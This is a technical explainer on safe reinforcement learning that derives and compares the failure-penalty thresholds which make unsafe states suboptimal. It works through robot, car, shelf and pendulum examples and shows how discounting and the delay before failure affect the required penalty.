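# How large a failure penalty must be to make unsafe states suboptimal

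## Failure penalties and what it means for one to be large enough

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A failure penalty is an amount the designer subtracts from the reward when the agent reaches a forbidden state, such as a robot lying on the ground. Even a penalty that looks severe can be too small. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) observes that engineers use such penalties widely, both in simulation and on real machines, but mostly choose their size by rule of thumb.

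Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, trained several simulated legged robots that were rewarded for moving forward, with a small deduction for effort, and whose runs ended if they fell. Suppose a robot like these has two gaits and must keep to the one it starts with. Walking earns 1 unit per step and can continue forever. Sprinting earns 5 per step, but after three steps the robot falls, receives the penalty and earns nothing more. If each step's reward counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, walking is worth 10 in total, and sprinting is worth 13.55 minus 0.729 times the penalty. Walking is therefore better only if the penalty is above about 4.87. At a penalty of 4, sprinting is worth about 10.6, so the robot does best by sprinting and falling. At a penalty of 5, sprinting is worth about 9.9, so the robot does best by walking.

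Failure can also be optimal because it stops further penalties. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) describes a small problem in which every move carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches a final state. In the deterministic version, the goal is two moves away and an unsafe final state is one move away. If entering the unsafe state carries the same penalty as any other move, the best plan is to go straight there, for a total penalty of 1 instead of 2. The goal becomes the better destination only when the penalty for entering the unsafe state is more than 2.

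### The decision problem

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. A state fully describes the situation at one moment, such as the position and velocity of every joint. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as applying a torque. The current state and action determine the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states if chance plays a part.

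A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, or a set of probabilities over actions.

The reward is the number the agent receives at each step. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along a trajectory, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. The discount factor γ is usually between 0 and 1 (it was 0.9 for the robot), and a small γ makes the agent give little weight to later rewards. Some papers leave out discounting, which is the same as setting γ = 1, and rely on every run ending.

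A policy's value function gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows that policy. The optimal value function gives the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from each state, and an optimal policy achieves it from every state. More than one policy may be optimal.

In this scheme, a failure penalty p lowers an agent's return by γᵗp if the agent fails at step t and leaves it unchanged if the agent never fails.

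### Failed, doomed and viable states

A failure state is one that the designer has declared off limits. These states are usually easy to list, but it is harder to tell which other states lead to them. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with two cars approaching a pedestrian, where the agent controls only the accelerator and the brake. One car can still stop, while the other has not yet hit the pedestrian but will do so even if it brakes at once.

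A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. At 50 metres from the pedestrian, it is in a viable state, meaning that some policy avoids failure for ever. At 30 metres, it is in a doomed state, where failure has not yet happened but no available action can prevent it. Full braking only delays the collision, which happens after two seconds. The time to failure, T, is the greatest number of steps that can pass between entering a doomed state and failing. For a car at this speed, the delay is at most four seconds, the time it takes to stop.

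The viability kernel is the set of all viable states. A trajectory that leaves the kernel ends in failure, so the last chance to avoid failure is at the last viable state, but the penalty comes only when the failure occurs. The designer generally cannot apply the penalty earlier, to all states outside the kernel, because identifying those states requires knowing how the system moves.

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, remark that researchers use the term "safe states" inconsistently, and their own usage differs from that of Thomas and colleagues. For example, a robot that has stumbled beyond recovery but has not yet hit the ground is in a "safe" state under one paper's usage and an "unsafe" state under the other's.

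| Source | Failure state | Doomed state | Viable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | safety violation | irrecoverable, hence unsafe | safe |
| Eisele and colleagues | unsafe | safe but unviable | safe and viable |
| Massiani and colleagues | in the failure set | in the unviability kernel, not yet failed | in the viability kernel |

### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers also disagree about what makes a policy safe, and here the disagreement changes the question about the penalty.

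In the strictest sense, a penalty p is large enough if every optimal policy avoids the failure set for all time from every viable state. Massiani and colleagues call such policies safe. They proved that, for deterministic systems, a finite penalty is enough whenever the time to failure has an upper limit.

In many problems, though, no policy can rule failure out. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives the example of planning an ascent of Everest, where every route carries some risk of death. The sensible aim there is to make failure as unlikely as possible, and then to choose the lowest-cost plan among those that do so. Nangue Tasse and colleagues similarly define a safe policy as one that minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever state it starts from. Under this definition, p is large enough when every optimal policy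 reaches that minimum. If the minimum is zero, this is the same as requiring every optimal policy to rule failure out.

The remaining meaning of "large enough" deliberately allows some failure. In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer attaches a cost to certain states or actions and accepts any policy whose expected cumulative cost stays within a budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular of the seven formulations they compare. Others limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, or require the constraint to hold with probability one. With a budget, the penalty sets how much reward a unit of cost is worth. It is meant to give the penalized problem the same optimal policies as the constrained one, but when the budget is above zero, often no finite penalty does.

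Suppose a policy fails in one run out of a hundred, and each failure has a cost of 1 with no discounting. The policy is unsafe under the strictest meaning of safety. If the aim is to minimize the probability of failure, it is safe only if no other policy fails less often. If the aim is to keep expected cost within a budget of 0.01, it is acceptable even if another policy would never fail. A budget of zero is equivalent to the strictest meaning when only failures have a cost.

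In some cases, the penalty should not exceed a threshold. Kolobov and colleagues imagine someone with a ticket for a concert that evening in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get them there in time, while a scheduled flight with a connection might not. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheaper scheduled flight is the rational choice despite its higher risk of failure. The penalty here reflects the actual loss, and raising it until the traveller hired the jet would give the wrong answer. The threshold matters when the designer intends the penalty to prohibit failure, or at least to make reducing risk the first priority.

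### The threshold and a sufficient bound

The penalty threshold, p*, is the smallest value above which every penalty makes all optimal policies safe, for a given definition of "safe". Under the strictest definition, a single threshold is enough because raising p lowers the expected return of every policy that might fail and doesn't change the return of policies that never fail. Once a risky policy's expected return falls below that of a policy that never fails, it stays below for all larger penalties.

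The words "above" and "all" in the definition both matter. Kolobov and colleagues give a three-state example in which one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 but ends half the time in a dead end, a state from which the agent can never reach the goal. With a penalty of 4 for the dead end, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The two actions tie, so an agent that fails half the time can still be optimal. Any penalty above 4 makes the safe action the only optimal one. A penalty of exactly 4 would be large enough if the definition required only some optimal policy to be safe.

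A sufficient bound is a weaker result. It is a formula for a penalty that is certainly large enough but may be much larger than necessary. In the robot example, if the designer knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 5 per step and that a sprint lasts at most three steps, the cautious assumption is that sprinting earns the full 13.55 before the fall and the safe alternative earns nothing. A penalty above 13.55/0.729, or about 18.6, is then large enough in every case. This is nearly four times the true threshold of 4.87, entirely because the designer doesn't know what walking is worth.

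Published formulas for the required penalty often give only an upper bound on the smallest penalty that works, and the notation can hide this. Massiani and colleagues write p* for the value their formula produces, but they state that it is generally only an upper bound. In one of their examples, a robot that can drive off a shelf, p* equals the smallest penalty that works.

Massiani and colleagues proved that, when the aim is to rule failure out, raising the penalty beyond the threshold does no harm to optimality. However, they also warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and badly conditioned numerical problems during training, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that large penalties lengthened the time to convergence. Setting the penalty by a sufficient bound far above the threshold can therefore make training harder.

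The threshold also depends on where the agent may start. If the robot starts on ice, careful walking earns only 0.2 per step and is worth 2 in total, while a sprint still earns 13.55 before the fall. The changeover is then at a penalty of (13.55 − 2)/0.729, or about 15.8. A penalty of 5 is enough for a robot that starts on firm ground and never meets ice, but far too small for one that starts on ice. A threshold for all viable states has to be large enough for the state that needs the largest penalty, so it can never be lower than the threshold for any single starting state.

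Massiani and colleagues make this distinction by defining safety both for a given point and for every viable point. Their theorem uses the stricter definition, which requires the policy to avoid failure from every viable state, so how often the agent starts in each one makes no difference. Starting frequencies do matter under a cost budget. Wachi and colleagues define the expected cost as an average over start states, so a policy can be dangerous from a rare start state and still stay within the budget.

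### Penalties paid once and penalties paid at every step

Some authors penalize failure once, on arrival in a failure state. Others, including Thomas and colleagues, make the failure state absorbing, meaning that the agent can never leave it, and apply a penalty C on arrival and at every step afterward. Discounted to the time of failure, these penalties are C, γC, γ²C and so on, which sum to C/(1−γ). A single penalty p = C/(1−γ) on arrival therefore has the same effect on the return of every policy.

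The conversion factor, 1/(1−γ), is large for common discount factors. At γ = 0.99 it is 100, so a per-step penalty of 1 is equivalent to a one-off penalty of 100. Eisele and colleagues train a safety filter, a component that overrides dangerous actions, with a reward of 1 for each acceptable step and a one-off penalty of 1/(1−γ) for failure. Their penalty is therefore equivalent to a per-step penalty of 1.

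The conversion requires γ to be below 1, C to be applied at every step forever after failure, and the agent to receive no other reward after failure. The second condition is easy to break by accident because many simulators end the run as soon as the robot falls. If the program then applies C only once, the one-off penalty is C instead of C/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, a designer who copied a per-step value into such a program would apply a hundredth of the intended penalty. If the agent can recover from failure and collect more reward, the required penalty is larger because it must also outweigh that later reward.

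From here on, p always means the one-off penalty.

### Optimal policies and trained ones

The threshold theorems show that optimal policies are safe when the penalty is above a certain size, but not that a learning algorithm will find such a policy. In practice the policy and the value function are usually neural networks, which can only approximate the optimum. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in that case.

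*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) also states explicitly that its analysis describes what happens after successful learning. It shows that whether a finite penalty is enough can depend on the objective. Several popular algorithms use entropy regularization, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions random. Under that objective, no finite penalty reproduces the constrained problem exactly, but above some finite penalty, the most probable action in each state is the same as in the constrained problem.

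Thomas and colleagues point out that an algorithm without a model of its surroundings must experience some failures during training before it can learn to avoid them, however large the penalty.

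## How the return available before failure sets the threshold

Suppose an agent chooses once between two paths. The safe path gives a reward of s at every step forever. The doomed path gives a reward of d at every step for T steps, and then the agent fails, receives the penalty p and gets no further reward. The time to failure, T, includes the step on which the agent commits to the doomed path, because that step already gives d.

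The safe path is worth s + γs + γ²s + ⋯, which equals s/(1 − γ). On the doomed path, the T payments are worth d(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), and the penalty takes away γᵀp because it arrives T steps after the choice. The safe path is the better one when

s/(1 − γ) > d(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) − γᵀp.

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = [d(1 − γᵀ) − s] / [(1 − γ)γᵀ].

For the robot that could walk or sprint, d = 5, s = 1, T = 3 and γ = 0.9, so the formula gives the same threshold of about 4.87.

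Now let d = 1, s = 0, γ = 0.9 and T = 5. The five payments are worth about 4.10 at the moment of choice. The penalty is discounted to 0.59 of its face value, so it has to be at least 4.10/0.59, or about 6.9, to cancel them. This is more than the 5 units the agent collects, because it receives them before the penalty and so discounts them less.

If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the threshold also rises tenfold, to about 69. A penalty of 50 would be enough for the original rewards but too small for the new ones, although the two tasks are otherwise identical. Whether a penalty is large enough therefore depends on the size of the rewards. It also depends on anything else the training objective rewards, such as random actions. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues found that any fixed penalty eventually became too small as they increased the weight on the entropy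 bonus for such actions.

The threshold is more sensitive to s than to d. Raising d by 0.1 raises the threshold by about 0.7, while raising s by 0.1 lowers it by about 1.7, because the safe path gives reward forever and the doomed path gives it for only five steps. The threshold falls to zero when s reaches about 0.41, where the doomed path still gives more than twice as much reward per step. Above that value, the safe path is better even without a penalty.

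### When failure does not end the run

So far, we have assumed that the agent earns no rewards after failure. If it instead receives the penalty once and keeps earning d at every step, the doomed path is worth d/(1 − γ) − γᵀp, and the threshold becomes (d − s)/[(1 − γ)γᵀ]. With the same numbers as before, the threshold rises from about 6.9 to about 16.9.

The difference is exactly 10, which is the value, at the moment of failure, of a reward of 1 per step forever. In general, if failure doesn't end the run, the penalty has to be larger by the value of whatever the agent can still collect afterward. For example, if someone sets the sprinting robot back on its feet as soon as it falls, it can walk from then on. That is worth 10, so the threshold rises from about 4.87 to about 14.87.

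Ending the run is itself a penalty whenever the later rewards would have been positive. A designer who changes a simulator so that the robot can get up and continue removes this penalty, and has to add the same amount to the failure penalty p. If the agent could expect only negative rewards after failing, a run that continues needs a smaller penalty than one that ends.

In some tasks, the agent can pass through an unwanted region and still reach its goal. A shortcut through the region can increase its return by reducing the number of steps it takes. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, analysed such tasks for deterministic systems without discounting. Each ordinary step has a small penalty, such as 0.1, and the penalty for each step in an unwanted region is a fixed multiple of that. They proved that the agent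 passes through as few unwanted regions as possible if the multiple is at least the number of steps in the longest detour it might need.

If the longest detour is 30 steps, its total penalty is 3. If a step in an unwanted region is penalized 30 times as much as an ordinary step, a single such step also incurs a penalty of 3, so no shortcut through the region can have a lower total penalty than the detour. A multiple slightly above 30 also rules out a tie.

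Leahy and colleagues also wanted the agent to treat some violations as worse than others, so they multiplied the penalty by the same factor again for each higher grade of violation. With a factor of 30, the penalties would be 0.1 for an ordinary step, 3 for the mildest violation, 90 for the next grade and 2,700 for the worst. They note that a smaller factor often works in practice and makes training converge faster.

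### The exact threshold in a deterministic problem

The two-path task has only one way to fail, but a realistic problem has many viable states, and the agent may be able to fail in many ways from each. In their proof, Massiani and colleagues give the exact condition for a penalty to be large enough in a deterministic system. From every viable state, the best return the agent can get safely must be higher than the penalized return of every policy that fails.

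Let V be the best safe return from some viable state. Let G be the return that a failing policy collects from the same state, leaving out the penalty, and let t be the step at which it fails. The condition is then V > G − γᵗp, or equivalently

p > (G − V)/γᵗ.

The threshold p* is the maximum of (G − V)/γᵗ over all viable states and all policies that fail from them. If this maximum is negative, failure is never worthwhile and no penalty is needed. In the two-path task, G is about 4.10, V is 0 and t is 5, so p* is again about 6.9.

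This expression is exact but seldom practical. Calculating it requires knowing the best safe return from every viable state and the return of every way of failing, and a designer who knew these would already have solved the problem. The published formulas replace G with a value at least as high, V with a value at least as low, and t with the longest possible delay. Each replacement is conservative, so the result is a sufficient bound.

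### A bound from the range of rewards

The simplest such bound uses only the highest and lowest possible rewards, r_max and r_min, the discount factor, and a limit on the delay before failure. Thomas and colleagues assume a deterministic system in which failure always comes within H steps once it has become unavoidable. Their agent receives −C at every step after failing, and they prove that every optimal policy takes only safe actions from viable states if

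C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

The proof compares an unsafe action with a safe one in three steps.

1. After an unsafe action, the agent fails within H steps. At best, it earns r_max at each of those steps and then −C at every later step. Its return is at most [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ).
2. After a safe action, the agent is still in a viable state and can stay safe for ever. At worst, it earns r_min at every step, so its return is at least r_min/(1 − γ).
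3. The safe action is certain to be better if the highest possible return in step 1 is below the lowest possible return in step 2. Rearranging that inequality gives the bound on C.

For rewards between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.99 and H = 10 as in all of Thomas and colleagues' experiments, the bound is about 0.106 per step, or about 10.6 as a one-off penalty. Ten steps at the maximum reward come to 10, and discounting adds a little because the penalty comes last. For deterministic tasks without discounting, Nangue Tasse and colleagues derived a similar bound, equal to the range of rewards multiplied by the longest time a run can take to end.

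Expressed as a one-off penalty, the bound of Thomas and colleagues is the two-path formula with d = r_max, s = r_min and T = H. The proof in effect assumes the most tempting two-path task that the range of rewards allows. Since such a task could occur, no smaller bound based on the same information would hold for every problem.

Thomas and colleagues count H from the first doomed state when they state their assumption, but in their proof they count it from the unsafe action, one step earlier. In the two-path task with T = 5, the agent reaches its first doomed state after one step and fails four steps later. Using H = 4 gives a penalty of about 5.2, which is too small because the doomed path is still worth 1 and the safe path is worth 0. Using H = 5 gives the correct penalty of 6.9. A designer who estimates the delay from the first doomed state should therefore add one before using the formula.

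### Comparing the best doomed state with the worst viable one

Massiani and colleagues derive a bound that makes use of more information. They look at the moment when a policy leaves the viability kernel and compare what can happen on either side of the boundary. Four quantities describe the rewards:

- D is the highest reward for one step in any doomed or failed state.
- L is the highest reward for any single action that does not lead to a viable state, including the action that leaves the kernel.
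- K is the lowest reward for any single action that keeps the agent inside the kernel.
- W is the return from the worst viable state when the agent behaves as well as it safely can.

Their first theorem says that every optimal policy is safe if

L + γ × (value of the best doomed state) < K + γW.

The left-hand side is the most the agent could get by leaving the kernel, and the right-hand side is the least it could get by staying in the kernel and then acting as well as it safely can. The value of the best doomed state already includes the penalty the agent will later receive.

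This is enough to make every policy that fails from a viable state suboptimal. Such a policy's trajectory has a last step inside the kernel. A second policy can copy the first up to that step, then choose an action that stays inside and act as well as it safely can from there. The two policies collect the same rewards until they diverge. After that, the failing policy gets at most the left-hand side of the inequality and the safe policy gets at least the right-hand side, so the safe policy is strictly better.

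The second theorem turns this condition into a penalty. From the first doomed state on its path, the agent can delay failure by at most T − 1 more steps. If doomed states pay positive rewards, the best case for the agent is to earn D for as long as possible. Massiani and colleagues also allow it to earn D on the step when it fails. The value of a doomed state is then at most

D(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) − γᵀ⁻¹p.

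Putting this into the condition of the first theorem and solving for p gives

p > [D(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) + (L − K)/γ − W] / γᵀ⁻¹.

The first term in the square brackets is the return the agent can collect while doomed. The second is the largest advantage the action of leaving could have over an action of staying. W is what the agent gives up by leaving, so a higher W lowers the bound. Dividing by γᵀ⁻¹ makes up for the discounting of the penalty during the delay. (Massiani and colleagues count the delay from the first doomed state, so the exponents in their version differ. They also give a formula for continuous time.) If every reward is zero, all the terms vanish and any positive penalty is enough.

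The theorem also shows why some finite penalty is always large enough under its assumptions. Raising p lowers the value of every doomed state without limit, while W and K don't depend on p, so the inequality must eventually hold. The argument requires an upper limit on T. A deterministic system with finitely many states always has one. If a doomed trajectory returned to a state it had already visited, the agent could repeat the loop forever and never fail, so the state would not have been doomed. T therefore can't exceed the number of doomed states.

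In the two-path task with T = 5, D and L are 1, and K and W are 0. The bound is about 7.9, compared with a true threshold of 6.9. The bound is higher by 1 because the formula allows for a reward on the step of failure, which the agent in this task never receives.

Massiani and colleagues say their result extends to failures that do not end the run, but they omit the derivation. Only the first term changes. R/(1 − γ) replaces D(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), where R is the highest reward anywhere in the problem, because an agent that can keep earning after it fails collects at most R/(1 − γ) in total. For the agent that keeps earning 1 per step after failing, the new bound is about 16.9, which equals the true threshold because the agent does collect a reward on the step when it fails.

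### How far the bounds can overshoot

Both bounds compare the best way of failing with the worst safe alternative, even if no agent ever has to choose between them. Two variations on the two-path task show how much this can matter. In both, γ is 0.9 and the best doomed path still gives a reward of 1 per step for five steps.

In the first variation, the safe path leads to a goal. Its reward is 0 for ten steps and then 1 per step for ever, which is worth about 3.49 at the start. The doomed path is worth 4.10 before the penalty, so a penalty of just over 1 makes it the worse choice. The bound of Thomas and colleagues stays at 6.9, because it allows for a safe agent earning the minimum reward of 0 for ever. The bound of Massiani and colleagues falls to 2.6, because W accounts for the goal.

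In the second variation, the agent starts in one of two unconnected rooms. The first room has the usual doomed path, but its safe path also gives a reward of 1 per step and continues forever, so failing is never worthwhile. In the second room, the safe path gives no reward, and the only action that leads to failure does so immediately and also gives no reward. Any positive penalty is enough in both rooms, but the bounds are 6.9 and 7.9 because they combine the rewards on the first room's doomed path with the lack of reward on the second room's safe path.

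| Task | True threshold | Bound of Thomas and colleagues | Bound of Massiani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paths, safe one pays 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Safe path reaches a goal after ten steps | 1.0 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Two separate rooms | 0 | 6.9 | 7.9 |

Neither bound is always the smaller one. The bound from Massiani and colleagues improves when even the worst viable state has good prospects, but W is usually hard to determine because it depends on the best safe policy. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs to their formula are often difficult to obtain, and they recommend it mainly as a guide to what makes the required penalty grow or shrink. The cruder bound is easier to apply once there is some estimate of the delay, because a designer who wrote the reward function usually knows the range of rewards.

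If the penalty is large enough, every viable state has a higher value than every doomed state. This condition is stricter than safety requires, but it means that the viability kernel can be recovered once the value function is known, because a single cut-off value separates the two sets.

### Why a larger penalty leaves the optimal safe behaviour unchanged

In a deterministic system, setting the penalty with a bound that overshoots the threshold doesn't make the optimal policy overly cautious. Raising p doesn't change the return of any policy that never fails, so it can't change which of those policies is best.

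Suppose the two-path task has a second safe path that gives a reward of 0.2 per step, for a return of 2. The doomed path's return is about −0.04 at a penalty of 7, −37 at 70, and −4,129 at 7,000. The returns of the two safe paths stay at 0 and 2, so the agent chooses the second safe path each time.

Massiani and colleagues prove this in general. Once the penalty is above the threshold, every viable state has the same value as in the constrained problem, where the agent may choose only among policies that never fail. They explain that forbidding failure amounts to deleting every action that leads from a viable state out of the kernel, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with fewer states and actions. With a sufficient penalty, no optimal policy takes the deleted actions, and the remaining choices are the same as before. Such a penalty is called exact in optimization, meaning that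 at a finite size it gives the penalized problem the same optimal solutions as the constrained one.

This also means that raising the penalty further above the threshold doesn't make the agent stay farther from failure. One of the test problems in *Viability of Future Actions* is a grid with three cliff squares in the middle of the bottom row and a target along the right-hand side. Every move gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the target. From the bottom left-hand corner, the shortest safe route runs through the squares right next to the cliff. Without an entropy bonus, that route is optimal at every penalty above the threshold, because an agent that moves exactly as intended gains nothing by keeping its distance. When Massiani and colleagues added an entropy bonus and increased its weight, the most probable route moved away from the edge and took longer to reach the target.

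A trained agent controlling a pendulum behaved similarly. It was rewarded for leaning the pendulum close to 40 degrees, an angle from which the motor was too weak to recover, and received a penalty of 90 if the pendulum passed 90 degrees. The pendulum leaned toward the target but stopped at an angle from which the motor could still recover. With more weight on the entropy bonus, it stayed closer to upright.

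All of this assumes that some policy has no risk of failure from any viable state. If every policy can fail by chance, the penalty affects every policy's return, and raising it can change which policy is best.

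## How delay and discounting enlarge the required penalty

In the two-path task with γ = 0.9, the threshold was about 6.9 when the agent failed five steps after its choice. If the agent fails after fifty steps instead and nothing else changes, the threshold is about 1,930. The table lists the thresholds for several delays, with a reward of 1 per step on the doomed path and 0 on the safe path.

| Steps before failure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | No discounting |
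|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 10.6 | 10 |
| 20 | 72 | 22 | 20 |
| 50 | 1,930 | 65 | 50 |
| 100 | 376,000 | 173 | 100 |

Without discounting, the threshold equals the number of steps before failure, because the penalty only has to cancel the rewards the agent collects in that time. With discounting, a penalty T steps away is multiplied by γᵀ. At γ = 0.9, almost all of the growth in the threshold comes from this shrinking weight. As the delay increases from 20 steps to 100, the discounted reward on the path to failure rises only from 8.8 to 10, while the weight of the penalty falls from 12 per cent to 0.003 per cent.

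The bound of Thomas and colleagues grows in the same way for rewards between 0 and 1. A designer who assumes a delay of 20 steps when the true delay is 10 therefore roughly doubles the penalty at γ = 0.99 and nearly quadruples it at γ = 0.9.

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues state that if the designer penalizes only failure itself, the smallest sufficient penalty generally grows exponentially with the length of the longest path through doomed states. The delay makes no difference, though, if failing is never worthwhile in the first place.

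### The threshold in continuous time

Whether a delay is long depends on how steeply the agent discounts future rewards. The planning horizon τ measures this. It is related to the discount factor γ by γ = e^(−1/τ), so a reward τ steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its size. The horizon is about 9.5 steps at γ = 0.9 and 99.5 steps at γ = 0.99.

A penalty T steps away has weight e^(−T/τ), where τ is the horizon. If failure comes one horizon after the choice, the penalty must be 2.7 times as large as an immediate one to have the same effect. At five horizons the factor is 148, and at ten it is about 22,000.

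Massiani and colleagues also derive a threshold for systems that move in continuous time, where rewards arrive at a rate instead of in steps. A reward rate of 1 is worth τ if it lasts forever and τ(1 − e^(−T/τ)) if it lasts for a time T. Let D be the highest reward rate in any doomed state, and suppose it is positive. Let W again be the best safe return from the worst viable state. A doomed state is then worth at most

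Dτ(1 − e^(−T/τ)) − p e^(−T/τ).

Every optimal policy is safe if this is less than W. Solving for p gives

p* = (Dτ − W)e^(T/τ) − Dτ.

The discrete-time formula had an extra term comparing the reward for an action that leaves the viability kernel with the reward for one that stays in it. That term disappears here because an action that takes no time earns no reward.

### A robot on a shelf

This sufficient bound is exact in the shelf example of Massiani and colleagues. A robot on a shelf of length L can drive forward or backward at speed v, or stand still. Its position x is 0 at the ledge and L at the far end. If it crosses the ledge, it falls at a constant speed, hits the ground after a time T and breaks.

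The robot loses 1 per unit of time while on the shelf, except at the far end, where it can rest without losing anything. It gains 1 per unit of time while falling. When it hits the ground, it receives the penalty p and the run ends.

The robot's optimal plan is either to drive to the far end and stay there or to drive to the ledge and fall, because stopping anywhere else on the shelf means losing 1 per unit of time forever.

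The temptation to fall is greatest at the ledge, where the robot can start falling at once and has the longest drive to the far end. From there, driving to safety takes a time L/v and is worth −τ(1 − e^(−L/(vτ))). Falling is worth τ(1 − e^(−T/τ)) − p e^(−T/τ). Driving to safety is the better plan when p is greater than

p* = τ(2 − e^(−L/(vτ)))e^(T/τ) − τ.

If L = 1, v = 0.2 and T = 1, crossing the shelf takes 5 units of time and the fall takes 1. With τ = 1, driving to safety is worth −0.99, and falling is worth 0.63 before the penalty. Discounting reduces the penalty to 37 per cent of its size, and the reduced penalty must outweigh a difference of about 1.63, so the threshold is about 4.4.

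The general formula gives the same answer, with D = 1 and W = −τ(1 − e^(−L/(vτ))). The formula doesn't overestimate the penalty here because the worst viable state, the ledge, is right next to the best doomed state, the top of the fall, so a robot at the ledge chooses between the two.

Robots that start farther from the ledge need a smaller penalty. With τ = 1 and no penalty, the robot drives over the ledge from any starting point within about 0.55 of it. That distance shrinks to 0.44 at a penalty of 3 and to 0.07 at 4.4. An engineer who always started the robot in the middle of the shelf would see no falls at a penalty of 2, although a robot that started at the ledge would still go over.

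### Why the threshold rises at both ends

The table shows how the threshold at the ledge changes with the planning horizon.

| Planning horizon τ | Cost of driving to safety | Reward for falling | Weight of the penalty | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.007 | 59 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 3.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 4.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5.9 |

With a horizon of 0.2, the robot has little to gain by falling, but it takes five horizons to hit the ground, so the penalty has almost no weight. Halving the horizon again, to 0.1, raises the threshold to about 4,400.

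With a long horizon, discounting barely reduces the penalty, but it also barely reduces the total loss from the drive to safety. The threshold is lowest, at about 4.24, when τ is near 1.45. As τ increases further, the threshold rises toward 6, the undiscounted sum of the 5 units lost on the drive and the 1 unit gained in the fall.

The running cost of staying safe causes this second rise. If driving on the shelf had no running cost, the threshold would fall steadily, from 29 at τ = 0.2 to 1.7 at τ = 1 and 1.05 at τ = 10. If the robot instead incurred a running cost of 1 per unit of time at the far end as well, the total cost of staying safe would grow with the horizon. The threshold would then rise without limit, reaching about 12 at τ = 10 and about 102 at τ = 100.

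A designer who finds the required penalty too large might therefore lengthen the horizon by raising γ, but this can also change which safe behaviour is optimal. Suppose one safe plan gives a reward of 2 at once and another gives 10 after twenty steps. At γ = 0.9, the delayed reward is worth 1.2, so the agent takes the 2. At γ = 0.99, it is worth 8.2, so the agent waits. Massiani and colleagues also argue that the discount rate helps determine the optimal safe behaviour, in addition to passing the penalty back to earlier states.

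Changing the control rate can also change the horizon by accident, because γ applies per step, not per second. At γ = 0.99, a controller that acts 50 times a second has a horizon of about 2 seconds. With the same γ, one that acts 500 times a second has a horizon of 0.2 seconds. If the shelf robot's times are in seconds and its reward per second stays the same, this increase in control rate would raise the threshold from 4.3 to about 60.

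### Penalizing an earlier state

Applying the penalty sooner also reduces how large it must be. Suppose the shelf robot receives the penalty halfway through its fall and still collects the reward for falling until it hits the ground. At τ = 0.2, the threshold drops from 59 to about 4.9. If the penalty comes as soon as the robot crosses the ledge, the threshold drops to 0.4. The reduction is smaller with a longer horizon. At τ = 1, the thresholds are 4.4 at the ground, 2.7 halfway down and 1.6 at the ledge.

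Massiani and colleagues conclude in *Safe Value Functions* that if one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalize the first. They connect this with the engineering maxim "fail fast". When the time to failure is long, the agent can put off a failure it can no longer prevent, which makes a larger penalty necessary.

A penalty applied before failure must meet a condition to leave the safe task unchanged. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues allow any cost signal that, from each viable starting state, has a positive expected total for every unsafe policy and a total of zero for every safe one. A penalty at the halfway point of a robot's fall meets this condition, since every falling robot passes that point and no safe robot reaches it.

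The last stretch of shelf before the ledge doesn't qualify, because a robot that starts there can still drive to safety. A penalty on that stretch would penalize the robot even if it did. In the grid with the cliff, a penalty on the squares beside the edge could also push the agent onto a longer route.

The designer doesn't have to identify every doomed state, only enough of them that every path to failure passes through at least one. Simulators often apply the penalty early in a cruder way, by treating a larger set of states as failures. In a test with a one-legged hopping robot, Massiani and colleagues applied the penalty as soon as the robot left a set of limits on its posture, which can happen before it hits the ground. Such a rule also forbids any recoveries the robot could have made from postures outside the limits.

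### When the time to failure has no upper limit

All of these thresholds depend on the delay before failure having a maximum. Suppose that an agent can choose among infinitely many doomed paths, one that fails after 1 step, one after 2 steps, and so on. Each gives a reward of 1 per step until failure, the safe path gives 0, and γ is 0.9. For any single doomed path, some finite penalty makes it worse than the safe path, but no finite penalty does this for all of them. At a penalty of 1,000, every path that lasts at least 44 steps is still better than the safe one, and at a penalty of 1,000,000, every path that lasts at least 110 steps is.

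The theorems therefore assume an upper limit on the delay. Such a limit always exists in finite deterministic systems but may not exist in systems whose states vary continuously.

In the pendulum example from the previous section, the motor at full power can just hold the pendulum still at a certain angle. Slightly beyond that angle, the pendulum falls, slowly at first. If the excess angle doubles every tenth of a second, an excess of 1 degree takes about 0.6 seconds to grow to 60 degrees, a thousandth of a degree takes 1.6 seconds, and a millionth of a degree takes 2.6 seconds. The delay has no upper limit, because the pendulum can start arbitrarily close to the balancing angle.

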